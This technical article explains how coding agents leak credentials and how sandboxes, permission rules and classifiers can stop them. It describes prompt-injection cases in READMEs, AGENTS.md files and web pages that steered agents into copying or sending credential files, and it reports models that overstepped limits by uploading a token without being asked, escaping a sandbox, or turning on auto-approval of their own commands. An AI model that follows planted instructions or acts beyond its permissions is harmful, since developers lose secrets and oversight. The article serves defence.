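# How coding agents leak credentials through files, environment variables and the network, and how to prevent it

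## How a coding agent comes to leak a credential

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands for a developer. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the GitHub Copilot agent in the Visual Studio Code editor. The developer types a request, such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent carries it out on the developer's computer or on a build server, a machine that compiles and tests a team's software.

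A credential is a secret that proves identity to a service, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a private key. Anyone who copies one can generally act as its owner until somebody revokes it. Developers keep many credentials accessible from the command line, because the tools that fetch code, publish packages and manage cloud servers need them every day. An agent that uses the same command line can access them too.

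### The agent loop and the access behind it

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that drives Codex. The program assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives, from the user's request and a set of standing instructions. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model gives its answer and control returns to the user.

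The model produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or a connection. The program then adds whatever a tool returns to the model's next prompt. If a command prints an access token, the token enters the prompt, which the program sends to the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that isolating the agent on the machine does not change this. Claude Code also writes every message and tool result to a plain-text file in the user's home folder, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, so any secret the agent displays is also saved to disk.

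A local agent has its user's access because the operating system has no separate identity for it. Gyorffy explains in *Your coding agent has your keys* that Unix file permissions depend on user ID, and that a command the agent starts has the same user ID as one the developer types. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

That access covers the two places where most credentials are kept. Many tools store them in files at well-known locations. Amazon's cloud tools use the `.aws` folder in the user's home folder, and the remote-login program SSH uses `.ssh` there. Other credentials are in environment variables, which are named values that a running program holds and by default passes to the programs it starts. If a developer's terminal holds a GitHub token in a variable, an agent started from that terminal receives a copy, and so does every test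 runner or package manager the agent starts. A program can list all its environment variables at once, which is called an environment dump. Developers do this innocently to find out why a build fails.

### Prompt injection

A coding agent that can access a credential won't leak it unless something directs the agent towards the secret. The cause that worries defenders most is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in what the model reads so that it acts on the attacker's behalf.

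A harmless example shows the mechanism. A developer downloads a public project and asks the agent to get it running. The project's README, the file that introduces it to newcomers, contains the usual installation steps, followed by a line telling AI assistants to write all their change notes in rhyme. The agent has to read the README to do its job, so this line enters the prompt along with the installation steps, and the next change note may well rhyme even though the developer never asked for that. A virus scanner would find nothing in the README because it contains no malicious code. Anthropic's *Secure deployment*, a guide to running agents in production, gives a similar example of a README with unusual instructions that Claude Code might incorporate into its actions.

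Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blame the architecture in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. The developer's request, the project's files and live outside data all reach the model as one stream of text, with no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Codex does label the messages in its prompt with roles, and Bolin explains that these roles rank the messages by how much weight they should have. The ranking guides the model but does not prevent it from acting on an instruction it finds in a file. How well it resists depends on its training.

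Injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in files, web pages or tool results. Project files are the most obvious carrier. In the coding tool Windsurf, even a filename could carry instructions, because the program copied filenames into the prompt. Developers also import rule files and "skills" (written guidance for a certain kind of task) from public collections. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 such skills. Connected services bring in more text, often through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer an agent extra tools. Auditing the connection does not make its contents safe. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a GitHub connector that passes every malware check can still load a poisoned README into the prompt.

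The attacker does not need to know how the machine's files are organised, either. In tests that Liu and colleagues ran on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, an agent told to look for cloud credentials started by searching the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home folder without further help because the full search was slow. Conventional malware follows a script, so it may fail on a machine that the script was not written for.

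Some attacks bypass the model, so its refusals, however reliable, cannot stop them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct one, the project's settings file defined a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a given moment. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before it reads project settings.

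### From steering to theft

To steal a credential, an outsider first steers the agent, which then obtains the secret from a file or an environment variable. The agent may next stage the secret, which means storing it in an intermediate place such as a temporary file. The last step is exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone not entitled to it.

The routes that a defender has to watch therefore do different jobs:

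| Route | Job in the chain | What the attacker has if the chain stops there | Main control |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reading credential files | Acquires the secret | Nothing; the secret is still on the machine | Limits on which files the agent can read |
| Dumping environment variables | Acquires the secret | Nothing; the secret is still on the machine | Removing or masking the variables |
| Sending data over the network | Takes the secret away | The secret | Limits on where connections can go |

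An agent can obtain a credential either by reading files or by dumping environment variables. An outside thief gets the credential only if the agent then sends it out, so a defender can prevent the theft by leaving the agent no way to reach credentials or no way to send them.

In practice, it is hard to completely block an agent from either acquiring credentials or sending them out. To prevent the first, the defender has to find every credential in files and variables, and people overlook some. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose credentials. Sending is hard to block completely because agents need the network to download packages and reach the model. According to Anthropic, any setup that permits outgoing connections can still leak data that the agent can read. An outside researcher disclosed one case in which the data left through Anthropic's own API,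 which the product needed to function.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic cautioned in May 2026 that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out SSH keys, and that without file limits, it could alter parts of the system to regain network access. A network block also applies only to the processes it covers, so a credential that the agent has copied into the project folder may still leak days later, when the developer uploads the project by hand.

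Blocking the sending step also gives less protection against harms other than theft. The secret may still end up in a saved transcript or in the prompt sent to the model's provider. An agent can misuse a credential at a service it is allowed to contact, for instance by deleting data, without sending the secret anywhere new.

### Attackers, users and the model itself

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by whether they come from external attackers, users, or the model. Any of the three can cause a credential to leak, and the defences work better against some than others.

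An external attacker relies on the indirect injection or software flaws already described. Users cause leaks through carelessness when they approve a command they do not understand or tell the agent to bypass a check that annoys them. An attacker can also trick a user into pasting in harmful instructions, which is called direct prompt injection. Anthropic staged such an attack on itself in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the AWS credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's safeguards in the model are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the request. Anthropic concluded that only protections in the environment could have stopped the attack, namely a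 file boundary around the credentials and a network control that blocked the upload whatever its purpose.

The model can also expose a secret without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case where a model uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributed this to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user had not intended. A filter for injected text would not have stopped the upload, because there was no injected text. A network allowlist, which limits the destinations an agent may contact, would probably not have stopped it either, since companies tend to include their own servers on the list. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the upload.

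Better models do not clearly reduce this last risk. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

### The layers of defence

A defender can place controls at several points, from the model's judgement to whether the credential is present at all.

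- The model may refuse. Training, standing instructions and classifiers (smaller models that screen inputs or actions) make it less likely to follow a planted instruction. These defences are probabilistic: they affect what the agent tends to do and set no limit on what it could do.
- Permission rules and approvals act before a tool runs. A permission rule is a setting by which the agent program allows, refuses or asks about an action. Claude Code checks its rules in the order deny, ask, allow, as the University of Vermont explains to its users. The reviewer need not be a person. In the current Claude Code a classifier reviews most actions by default, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.
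- A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a process can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits.
- An egress proxy is a program that outgoing connections must pass through and that decides which to let out, usually by comparing the destination with an allowlist. Many sandboxes include one.
- Keeping credentials away removes the thing worth stealing. Where the work requires a credential, masking can substitute for it: the agent's commands get a placeholder, and a proxy outside the agent's environment inserts the real value into approved requests.

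Permission rules, which people often confuse with a sandbox, check the text of a command before it runs. A rule that allows the command for a project's tests matches only a couple of words, but the tests are a program that can open any file the user can open. A sandbox takes effect when the program tries to open the file, so the limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* gives the same reason for caution about automatic approval, explaining that the editor interprets commands on a best-effort basis and that a match with a rule doesn't prove the effects are safe.

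Approval settings are also weak if the agent can edit the file that stores them. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that allowed instructions hidden in source code to make the assistant change the editor's settings and turn on automatic approval of its own commands.

### What a shell sandbox leaves uncovered

Permission rules are still needed with a sandbox, because the sandbox may cover only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which as of October 2026 is off by default, covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web run outside it, under permission rules. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside it, and Anthropic says they have the user's full access.

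The agent can read a credential file by running a shell command that prints it or by opening it with its built-in reading tool. A sandbox limit on reading blocks the shell command but not the reading tool. Similarly, a list of allowed domains for shell commands does not restrict the built-in web fetcher. By default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole disk, including credential files, so even the shell command works until someone sets a limit.

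Other products sandbox different parts of the agent. The Codex sandbox covers both the commands the agent starts and its built-in file operations, according to the June 2026 text of OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Bolin wrote in January 2026 that Codex does not sandbox MCP tools, which have to enforce their own guardrails. As of December 2026, the Visual Studio Code sandbox for Copilot sessions covers shell commands and their child processes, but not the built-in file tools. Users can extend it to MCP servers that the session starts. Turning the sandbox on does not block outgoing connections by default, so a developer who does only that may have limited the agent's ability to acquire a credential but not its ability to send one out.

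A shell sandbox may also fail to cover every shell command. Claude Code can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, subject to the permission settings, and users can exempt particular commands. If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing or the computer runs Windows without its Linux layer, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Anthropic provides settings that forbid the retry and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start.

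Putting the whole agent program inside the boundary is more thorough. One way Anthropic lists is a wrapper, still a research preview in November 2026, that applies the same operating-system limits to the entire Claude Code process. The others are a container, which gives the agent its own view of files and network, and a virtual machine, which gives it a separate operating system. File tools, hooks and local MCP servers then fall under the same limits as shell commands. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for unattended sessions. The boundary protects only what is outside it, so the agent can still read any credential that the developer copies into the container and any home folder shared with it.

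## How often models and approval prompts stop a theft

If an agent can access a credential and the network is open, a theft fails only when the model refuses to carry it out or a reviewer, human or automatic, refuses to approve it. Published tests of these two layers range from near-perfect resistance to almost none, and much of that variation exists because the tests counted different things.

### A theft at the user's request

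The worst result for a model comes from the February 2026 exercise in which Anthropic tricked one of its employees into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent the contents of the AWS credentials file to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

The request to send the file came from the user, so the model had no mismatch to notice between the action and the user's wishes. Anthropic says a human contractor given the script would have done the same. That may be generous to the model, since a careful contractor might have asked why a setup routine needed to send passwords to a stranger. But developers have legitimate reasons to move credentials between machines, and a model that refused every such request would obstruct them.

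If each run had the same chance of success, 24 successes in 25 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99.9% for this prompt's true success rate. Repeating the prompt shows how much the model's behaviour varies from run to run, but it tests only one attacker's wording. A blunter request might have failed every time, so the result doesn't mean that phishing works against Claude Code 96% of the time. It does show that a defender can't rely on the model to refuse when someone has deceived its user.

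The investigation itself created a smaller risk when the team shared the working prompt on Slack. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the team added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt. Anyone who keeps samples of such attacks should store them where agents won't read them.

### Resistance to planted instructions

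Recent models do much better when the instructions come from outside. On Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, according to Anthropic. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, the success rate rose to 5–6%.

Repetition alone would explain a rise of that size. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so at least one succeeds about 9.5% of the time. The measured figure is lower, although an attacker who learns from failures ought to do better than one who repeats blindly. Rounding may account for the difference, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, would give 5.8% after 100 attempts. Attempts on the same target may also tend to fail together, because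 in some scenarios nothing the attacker tries works.

An older model's results show this clustering. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's published document about the model's tests), a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but only 78.6% of cases had one by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced that figure to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed against the same model without safeguards, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

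System cards for later models give lower figures in comparable tests. The Decoder reports Gray Swan results from the Claude Opus 5 card and a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios. Digital Applied (2026) gives results from the June 2026 Claude Fable 5 card, including those from a test of adaptive attacks on coding tasks.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success | Reported by |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
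| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | 1 | About 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | 100 | 5–6% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
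| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Only rows with the same test and the same number of attempts are comparable. In those rows, the newer models do better. Fable 5's attack success rate on coding tasks is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. The meaning of a rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. A rate of 0.41% per scenario would mean that nearly every target withstood 200 attempts, whereas at 0.41% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed more than half the time.

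All the models in the table are Anthropic's, and the figures come from the company's own publications. System cards also report how often a model refuses a user who openly asks for harmful code. That is a different ability from resisting an instruction hidden in a README, and a model could do well at either one and badly at the other. According to Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.1, the model refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

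Even a low attack success rate leaves some risk when an attack reaches many machines. If 10,000 agents each read the same poisoned file once, and the benchmark rate of 0.1% applied, about ten would follow the attacker's instructions. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Differences between editors and models

The broadest public test of coding agents is older and found them much weaker at resisting attacks. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried 314 malicious instructions once each, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers planted each instruction in a rule file, which developers download to give an agent coding guidelines. A script then opened a project in Cursor 1.2.2 or in Visual Studio Code 1.102 with GitHub Copilot, asked the agent to tidy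 up the code, and logged the commands it ran. The researchers had turned on automatic approval, so the results show what the agents did when nobody reviewed their commands.

On a TypeScript project, the overall attack success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor in Auto mode, which chooses the model automatically. Of the 314 instructions, 39 targeted credentials. Fourteen of these had the agent search for unprotected credentials in places such as plain files, command history and private keys. The others included guessing passwords and recording keystrokes.

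| Editor and model | All credential attacks | Searches for unprotected credentials |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor, Auto | 31 of 39 (79%) | 13 of 14 |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 32 of 39 (82%) | 11 of 14 |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 of 39 (64%) | 9 of 14 |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 of 39 (41%) | 8 of 14 |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 of 39 (41%) | 11 of 14 |

Claude 4 Sonnet complied with twice as many credential attacks in Cursor as in Copilot, which suggests that resistance depends on the program around the model as well as on the model. Copilot's advantage was smaller in searches for unprotected credentials, the attacks most like the theft of credential files. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with those as often as Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet did. There were 14 attacks, each run once, so a difference of two or three could be due to chance.

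The study counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched its intent, even if the command did not complete the attack. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successes had carried out the attack in full. Cursor in Auto mode complied with 31 of the 39 credential attacks on the TypeScript project but only 17 on a PyTorch project. The study also ran nine exfiltration attacks on each of the five projects, and 25 of the 45 runs succeeded.

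The attacker's wording mattered more than the developer's. In a side experiment with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded depending on the developer's request, and between 0 and 19 depending on how the attacker presented the demand in the planted text. Success rates therefore depend partly on the text the researchers wrote, and an attacker whose first version fails can write another. The products have also changed since 2025, so the percentages do not describe current versions of Cursor or Copilot.

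An October 2026 test by the security company Adversa AI showed that the choice of model still matters. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Adversa had GitHub Copilot's command-line tool read a web page with hidden instructions. The tool was in autopilot mode, which lets it act without asking for approval. The contents of a file of production secrets reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused it. Heaton doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 50% figure may be imprecise. Five successes in ten, for example, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

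Copilot CLI has a setting called Auto that chooses the model for the user. Adversa objects that a user on Auto "does not choose, and does not see" which model handles the session. But when GitHub (2026) introduced the setting in April, it said that the program shows which model it used and that the user can switch at any time. GitHub says the models behind Auto change over time, so a team that has tested one model's resistance can rely on that test only if it selects the model itself.

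GitHub declined to treat Adversa's finding as a vulnerability. It told the technology news site The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content, as Heaton reports. The attack did need a user to do this, with autopilot on, but developers routinely ask agents to read web pages and can't tell in advance which pages are hostile. Because GitHub doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, a software update may never remove it, so teams have to protect themselves through how they configure and use the agent.

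### What people approve

Approval prompts let the user block an agent's action before it happens. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the program asked the user before the agent wrote a file, ran a command or used the network, but not before it read a file. Even an attentive user might therefore have had no chance to object until the agent had already read a credential.

Anthropic's usage data shows that users approved roughly 93% of approval prompts. The developer website Hyrax reports a later figure of 97% from the company's production data. These rates do not by themselves show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of an agent's requests if 97% were harmless. The risk of theft depends on how many of the dangerous requests users approve.

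Anthropic also measured how often people catch dangerous commands at approval prompts. Hyrax reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. People who see many requests pay less attention to each one, which is known as approval fatigue. Frequent prompts may also lead users to turn them off entirely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users can avoid the constant clicking by setting up a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or by starting the program with an option that disables all permission prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

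Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch for the agent going off course instead of checking each step. This works for ordinary mistakes, which tend to develop over several steps, but does little against a theft that takes one command and, as in the Copilot test, less than half a minute.

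People seem to judge plans more critically than single commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, and Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. The comparison is loose, because a user may reject a plan over taste, but it suggests that a few substantial questions get more attention than many small ones. Sandboxing can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut them by 84%, because commands that stay inside its boundary need no approval.

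Command approval also misses harmful code that the agent writes into the project. Liu and colleagues tested 314 attacks that tried to make the agent put a harmful action into a program file, and 277 (88.2%) produced a file containing it. Such code runs when the developer next starts the program, without triggering an approval prompt. The developer has to review the agent's changes before running them, and running the project inside a sandbox limits what an overlooked change can do.

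### What an automatic reviewer catches

A classifier can review an agent's actions without tiring as a person would. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions, the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and for API and cloud-provider users, though Anthropic planned to change those defaults within about a month. A defender should check which mode is active, because colleagues on different plans may have different reviewers.

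The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the human testers saw, and its rate stayed the same however long the session had run. Anthropic says that it catches about 83% of real cases of overeagerness before they happen. Resilient Cyber reports that it wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions in ordinary use, few enough that users have little reason to turn it off. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

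*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found that auto mode had a much higher miss rate on harder tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up old branches of code without specifying which ones to delete. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the researchers wrote 128 scenarios from four kinds of maintenance work and ran them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took 253 actions. Another Claude model labelled each action as permitted or not, and people checked its labels. Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions it should have stopped.

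Those 115 misses had two causes. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, mainly because auto mode did not send it file edits, and BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the misses bypassed it in this way. The classifier reviewed the other 64 and approved them, a miss rate of 70% on the harmful actions it reviewed. It also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it reviewed. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, and none of the four kinds of work involved stealing credentials, so the 81% figure does not estimate how many thefts would get through. The study does show that the 17% figure holds only for a certain mix of cases, and that a classifier cannot stop actions that are not sent to it.

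A wrong decision can also hinder the response to an attack. Willison (2026) describes an August demonstration in which auto mode let a malicious program start and then blocked the command Claude issued to stop it.

The model and the classifier often fail on the same attacks, so multiplying their failure rates can understate how many get through. If a model followed 2% of attacks and a classifier missed 17% of the resulting actions, only 0.34% of attacks would get through, provided that the two failed independently. Their failures overlap because both check an action against the user's request, and in the February exercise that request was the attack. Human approval has a similar weakness in that situation, since an employee who has agreed to run a colleague's setup prompt expects to approve its steps.

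### Actions that only judgement can stop

These layers are still useful because they make theft rarer. Many attackers leave a poisoned file in a public place and can't adapt it to each victim. Against them, a model that follows one planted instruction in a thousand prevents nearly all the thefts that a model following half of them would allow. If a team has not yet set up a sandbox, or the agent's work requires wide access, the model and the reviewer may be the only defenses. Anthropic says it designed auto mode for this situation.

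Models and approval prompts also cover actions that a sandbox cannot distinguish, because a sandbox restricts access only by file and by destination. If an agent needs a database password and a connection to the database, the sandbox has to allow both, and it will then allow the agent to delete the customer table as well as read it. Similarly, if an agent may publish to a company's code repository, the sandbox will allow it to put a token in a public file there. Catching these actions requires comparing them with the task, which the model, a classifier or a developer reading the proposed change might do.

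Review is more useful before an agent acts than after. Anthropic points out that once a planted instruction has led an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore inspects tool output before it reaches the model, although this adds some delay and misses some attacks. A small, fast model can do the inspection.

Human approval is more useful when a team saves it for risky moments, because attention is limited. Heaton considers unattended modes acceptable inside a team's own code, but recommends turning confirmation prompts back on when the agent reads an unfamiliar web page, issue report or software package. Heaton also advises choosing a specific model instead of Auto, and keeping production credentials off developers' machines so that a wrong decision by the model or the reviewer exposes only a development key.

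## Blocking reads of credential files

The operating system can prevent a theft by refusing to open the credential file, even if the model follows a planted instruction and the reviewer approves the command. However, someone has to specify which files to block. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, so the first step is to list the credential files.

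### Where the credentials are

The table lists the usual places on a developer's machine. The sign `~` stands for the user's home folder.

| Location | What it holds | What a thief could do with it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `.env` files in projects | Database passwords and API keys for the application | Read or change the application's data, or run up bills with paid services |
| `~/.aws`, `~/.azure`, `~/.config/gcloud`, `~/.kube` | Cloud logins | Control servers and stored data with the developer's rights |
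| `~/.npmrc`, `~/.pypirc` | Package-registry tokens | Publish malicious packages under the developer's name |
| `~/.ssh` | Private keys | Log in to servers and push code, unless a passphrase protects the key |
| `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.config/gh` | Passwords and tokens for code-hosting services | Copy or change private repositories |
| `~/.bash_history`, `~/.zsh_history` | Earlier commands, some with passwords in them | Use whatever those passwords open |
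| `.mcp.json` and other MCP configuration | Keys for connected tools | Use those tools as the developer |
| `~/.claude`, `~/.codex` | The agent's own login and transcripts of past sessions | Use the developer's AI account, or collect secrets that earlier sessions displayed |

Many of these files are plain text. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, analysed 6,943 machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware and found that they had yielded 33,185 unique secrets, nearly five per machine. Most of the machines were build servers, so the average may not hold for laptops. An agent running as the same user can open the same files, though the malware did not need one.

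An inventory also reveals credentials that nobody uses any more. Revoking and deleting them is better than blocking access to them, because a later mistake in a settings file can't expose them.

### Why sandboxes leave these files readable

Sandboxes tend to restrict writing more than reading. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read nearly the whole disk but can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer has added. Wide read access is convenient because builds read compilers, libraries, certificates and settings from many places, and a stricter default would break different tools on different machines.

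In July 2026 the security company Backslash showed that wide read access in Codex can expose credentials. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, planted an instruction in a project's AGENTS.md, a file of project conventions that Codex loads before each task. The instruction presented copying a credential file as routine setup. Waizman then gave Codex a trivial, unrelated task in exec mode, which is meant for automation and runs commands without asking for approval. Codex copied the file to a temporary folder, completed the task and gave no warning.

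Across the tests, Codex read and copied the AWS credentials file, the npm settings file, which contains publishing tokens, and the user's Git configuration. The Git configuration may not contain a password, but it names the program that stores the user's Git credentials, which can make them easier to retrieve.

The sandbox was on during the attack and worked as designed. Its `workspace-write` mode restricts where commands can write but not what they can read, and it allows writes to the temporary folder. The demonstration ended with a copy on the same machine, although Waizman calls this credential exfiltration. Network access is off by default in that mode, so an attacker would have needed it turned on or another way to collect the copy.

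In current versions of Codex, the model refuses and stops when a setup command like the one Waizman used targets a known credential path. At the time of the report, exec mode still ran without approval prompts and the sandbox still allowed the read, so the fix relied on the model recognising the request. Waizman warns that the fix may not cover less direct requests.

Waizman advises against using exec mode on repositories the user did not write, and recommends reviewing AGENTS.md as carefully as a build script. Reviewing the file once, when the project arrives, may not be enough, because any process that can write to it can plant an instruction later. Waizman therefore also recommends blocking the agent's access to credential paths, which works even if nobody notices the instruction.

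### Closing the home folder or naming the paths

A defender can deny the whole home folder and reopen the project inside it, or leave the home folder open and deny particular paths.

| Situation | Home folder denied, project reopened | Named paths denied |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A newly installed tool saves a token in the home folder | Blocked | Readable until someone adds the path |
| An old backup of a key lies elsewhere in the home folder | Blocked | Readable unless listed |
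| A secret is inside the project | Readable unless listed | Readable unless listed |
| A secret is in a system folder or on a mounted drive | Readable unless listed | Readable unless listed |
| A build tool needs its cache or settings | May fail until someone reopens the folder | Usually works |

Blocking reads of the whole home folder is better for regular use than blocking a list of named paths, because mistakes tend to show up as failed builds. If the list omits a credential file, no error occurs, so the defender may not find out until after a theft. The list takes only minutes to set up, though, so it is a useful first step.

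The procedure is as follows:

1. Turn on the sandbox, deny the home folder and reopen the project.
2. Run the build and the tests. When a tool fails because it cannot read something, reopen the narrowest folder that fixes it.
3. Deny the secret files inside the project.
4. Add permission rules for the agent's built-in file tools if the sandbox does not cover them.
5. Put a dummy file in a denied folder and ask the agent to open it, once with a shell command and once with its file tool. Both attempts should fail.

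Reopening too much in the second step can undo the protection. For example, the `~/.config` folder holds harmless preferences for many programs, but also the token for GitHub's command-line tool. The developer also needs to start the agent in a project folder. If they start it in the home folder, the home folder becomes the project and the settings reopen all of it.

Excluding a troublesome program from the sandbox is riskier than reopening a blocked folder, because the program then runs without file or network limits. Claude Code's permission rules still apply to it. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* blocks reads of the home folder and reopens selected parts, but also runs all Git commands outside the sandbox.

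Blocking reads of SSH keys stops Git from working over SSH inside Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, where it can work only if it can read the key. On macOS, Git over SSH fails in the sandbox even when the key is readable. A team can leave the keys blocked and have the developer push the agent's work by hand, which also gives the developer a chance to review it.

### Settings for Claude Code and Codex

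The Claude Code example below blocks reads of the home folder, except for the project folder. It belongs in the project's `.claude/settings.json` and uses the sandbox rules that Anthropic documented in October 2026.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.npmrc)",
      "Read(~/.git-credentials)",
      "Read(~/.config/gh/**)",
      "Read(~/.claude/.credentials.json)",
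      "Read(./.env)",
      "Read(./.env.local)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env", "./.env.local"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The two lines after `enabled` make Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start and keep it from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. The `permissions` part covers the built-in file tools and should list every credential path in the inventory.

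Codex can enforce the same boundary with a permission profile, a named set of file and network rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* described profiles as a beta feature in July 2026. This example goes in `~/.codex/config.toml`:

```toml
default_permissions = "closed-home"

[permissions.closed-home.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 4
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "write"

[permissions.closed-home.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
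"." = "write"
".codex" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
"**/.env.*" = "deny"
```

The Codex profile grants access only to the paths it lists, which are the system files that common tools need, a temporary folder and the project, so it doesn't need a line denying the home folder. Network access stays off unless the profile enables it. A profile can instead deny specific paths by extending the built-in `:workspace` profile and adding entries such as `"~/.aws" = "deny"`. OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile to inherit its protections. One of those protections makes the project's `.codex` folder read-only, which the example above sets explicitly.

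Codex ignores the default profile and its read denials if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, or if someone starts Codex with the older `--sandbox` option. If an administrator has set a list of allowed profiles, Codex uses profiles anyway. Waizman's test used the older option, and teams with scripts from that period should check for it.

#### Which rule wins

In both products, the rule with the more specific path takes precedence. The rule that opens the project therefore overrides the one that blocks the home folder around it, and the rule that denies access to `.env` overrides the one that opens the project. If two Codex rules name the same path, deny overrides write, and write overrides read.

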